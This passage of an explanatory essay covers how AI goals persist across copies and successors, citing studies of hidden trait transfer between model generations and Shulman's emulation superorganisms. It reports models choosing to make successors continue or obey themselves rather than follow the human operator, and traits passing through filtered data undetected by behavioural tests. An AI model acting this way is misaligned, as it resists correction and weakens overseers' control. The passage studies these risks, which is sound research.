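Yampolskiy compares the errors a system makes in copying itself to biological mutations. Bugs that don't harm performance are hard to detect, so they can build up until a system malfunctions or misjudges its successors. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of altering the goal unnoticed, the goal has a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites intact. For a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites, the chance of an unnoticed change would have to be about 1 in 9,500 per rewrite. A system could prevent small errors from adding up by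 comparing each successor with a stored original, though the comparison would get harder as the designs changed.

### What successors inherit in experiments

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, measured this kind of loss in a chain of language models. They trained a copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to prefer owls, and had it write 30,000 continuations of number sequences. They kept those containing only digits and punctuation, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeated the process for ten generations.

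The preference was still passed on, but it weakened. When asked to choose an animal, the first model mentioned owls every time, the next generation 55.6% of the time, and the tenth generation 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them. The change associated with owls inside the network faded more slowly, and the tenth generation kept more than half of it at the layer the researchers mainly used. When the usual system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) was removed, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but the internal change remained. An inherited trait can therefore persist even when a behavioral test doesn't detect it.

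These results come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because a large share of their outputs passed the filter. In another chain, few outputs passed and the trait died out. Each generation also started from the original model, which had no preference for owls, and this repeatedly pulled the chain back toward having none. Vo and colleagues report that in a similar study by Roe and others, the seven traits tested usually decayed or held steady. They also cite earlier work by Cloud and others, in which this hidden transfer required the two models to share a base model or behave alike. So whether a successor inherits such a trait can depend on the design it starts from.

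Unlike those models, the ones in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) chose what to pass on, though only in hypothetical scenarios. Hao and Ho trained five open-weight models on short dialogues that identified the model as its weights, the process now running, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues expressed no wishes or plans. Hao and Ho then told each model that it had developed a more capable successor and asked how to configure the successor.

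| What the model had learned to identify with | Successor continues the model | Successor obeys the model | Successor follows the human operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific (original models) | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Its weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| The running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Its model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Its goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

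Models were much more likely to make the successor a continuation of themselves if it could share what they identified with. The original models almost always handed the successor over to the operator. But in another scenario, which asked only whether the successor should have the model's current preferences or different ones, they chose the current ones 98% of the time. Omohundro predicted this pattern, but Hao and Ho tested only multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations and trained each version of a model only once.

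Agents that can edit their own values don't always protect them. In a further experiment on the polygon problem, Liang and colleagues let the agents revise their value statements in every session. The differences in performance between the groups shrank about threefold, as the openness group got worse and the conservation group improved. The statements grew to several times their original length, and most became specific to the task. This doesn't show that self-revision erases final goals, because the statements only described how to work toward the agents' final goal of improving the program's score. A system that protects its final goal may still change everything that serves it.

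### Shulman's superorganisms

Goals would last longer if a whole group worked to preserve them. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favor such groups among emulations, which are software copies of human brains. He calls a group of related copies a "superorganism" if each is willing to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims. In a seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), he applied the argument to intelligent programs in general.

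An emulation's willingness to be deleted would be economically valuable. Its owner could save its state at its most alert moment, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The owner could also try different training methods on millions of copies and build the next generation from the best ones. Copies that cared about their own survival would try to escape, but members of a superorganism would cooperate.

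Deleting copies also prevents their goals from drifting. Copies with different experiences would gradually develop different values, so a superorganism would replace each one after a limited time with a new copy of the same saved state. It could then have billions of members with identical loyalties.

Shulman expects competition to favor superorganisms, groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared goals. Owners would keep making copies until wages fell to the cost of the hardware. Even a small productivity advantage would then let one line of copies outbid the others for computers. Countries that banned the practice might fall behind economically and militarily. He also imagines a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Self-interested individuals would see that as a disaster, but a superorganism could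 replace its losses with new copies.

If Shulman is right, the goals that survive may have little to do with why their holders succeeded. Competition would select for productivity and a willingness to be deleted, but copies made from a saved state would also inherit the original's other goals, whether or not those goals helped. Resetting the copies would keep experience from changing those goals. A large population could end up with the goals of the few people or programs that supplied the first successful templates. Shulman therefore suggests selecting, testing and cultivating early emulations for benevolent character.

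The templates would still have to change as their owners trained new skills into them. If an owner made a new template every week, each with a 1% chance of an unnoticed change in goals, there would be about an even chance that the goals had changed after 69 weeks. Shulman also sees a danger in competition, because lineages struggling to survive might have to adopt any change that raised output, even one that risked insanity or different values. He thinks superorganisms could avoid this by forming a single global authority, a "singleton", with joint inspection teams that they regularly reset to a saved state. Starting goals would then last only if the superorganisms coordinated early enough.

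Robin Hanson disputes the scale of these effects in *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias). He notes that evolution and human organizations achieve strong loyalty in small groups, such as teams and firms, but much less in large ones, such as nations. As copies adapt to different jobs, what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind, so a superorganism that kept resetting to a single version would innovate less. He thinks contracts and property rights would provide most of the benefits more cheaply, since an emulation could agree before being copied that each copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

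Hanson accepts that copies of the same intensively trained worker would share values more easily and cooperate somewhat better. But he thinks there would be many such groups, each about as large as it was efficient to train together, and the goals of many different founders would survive.
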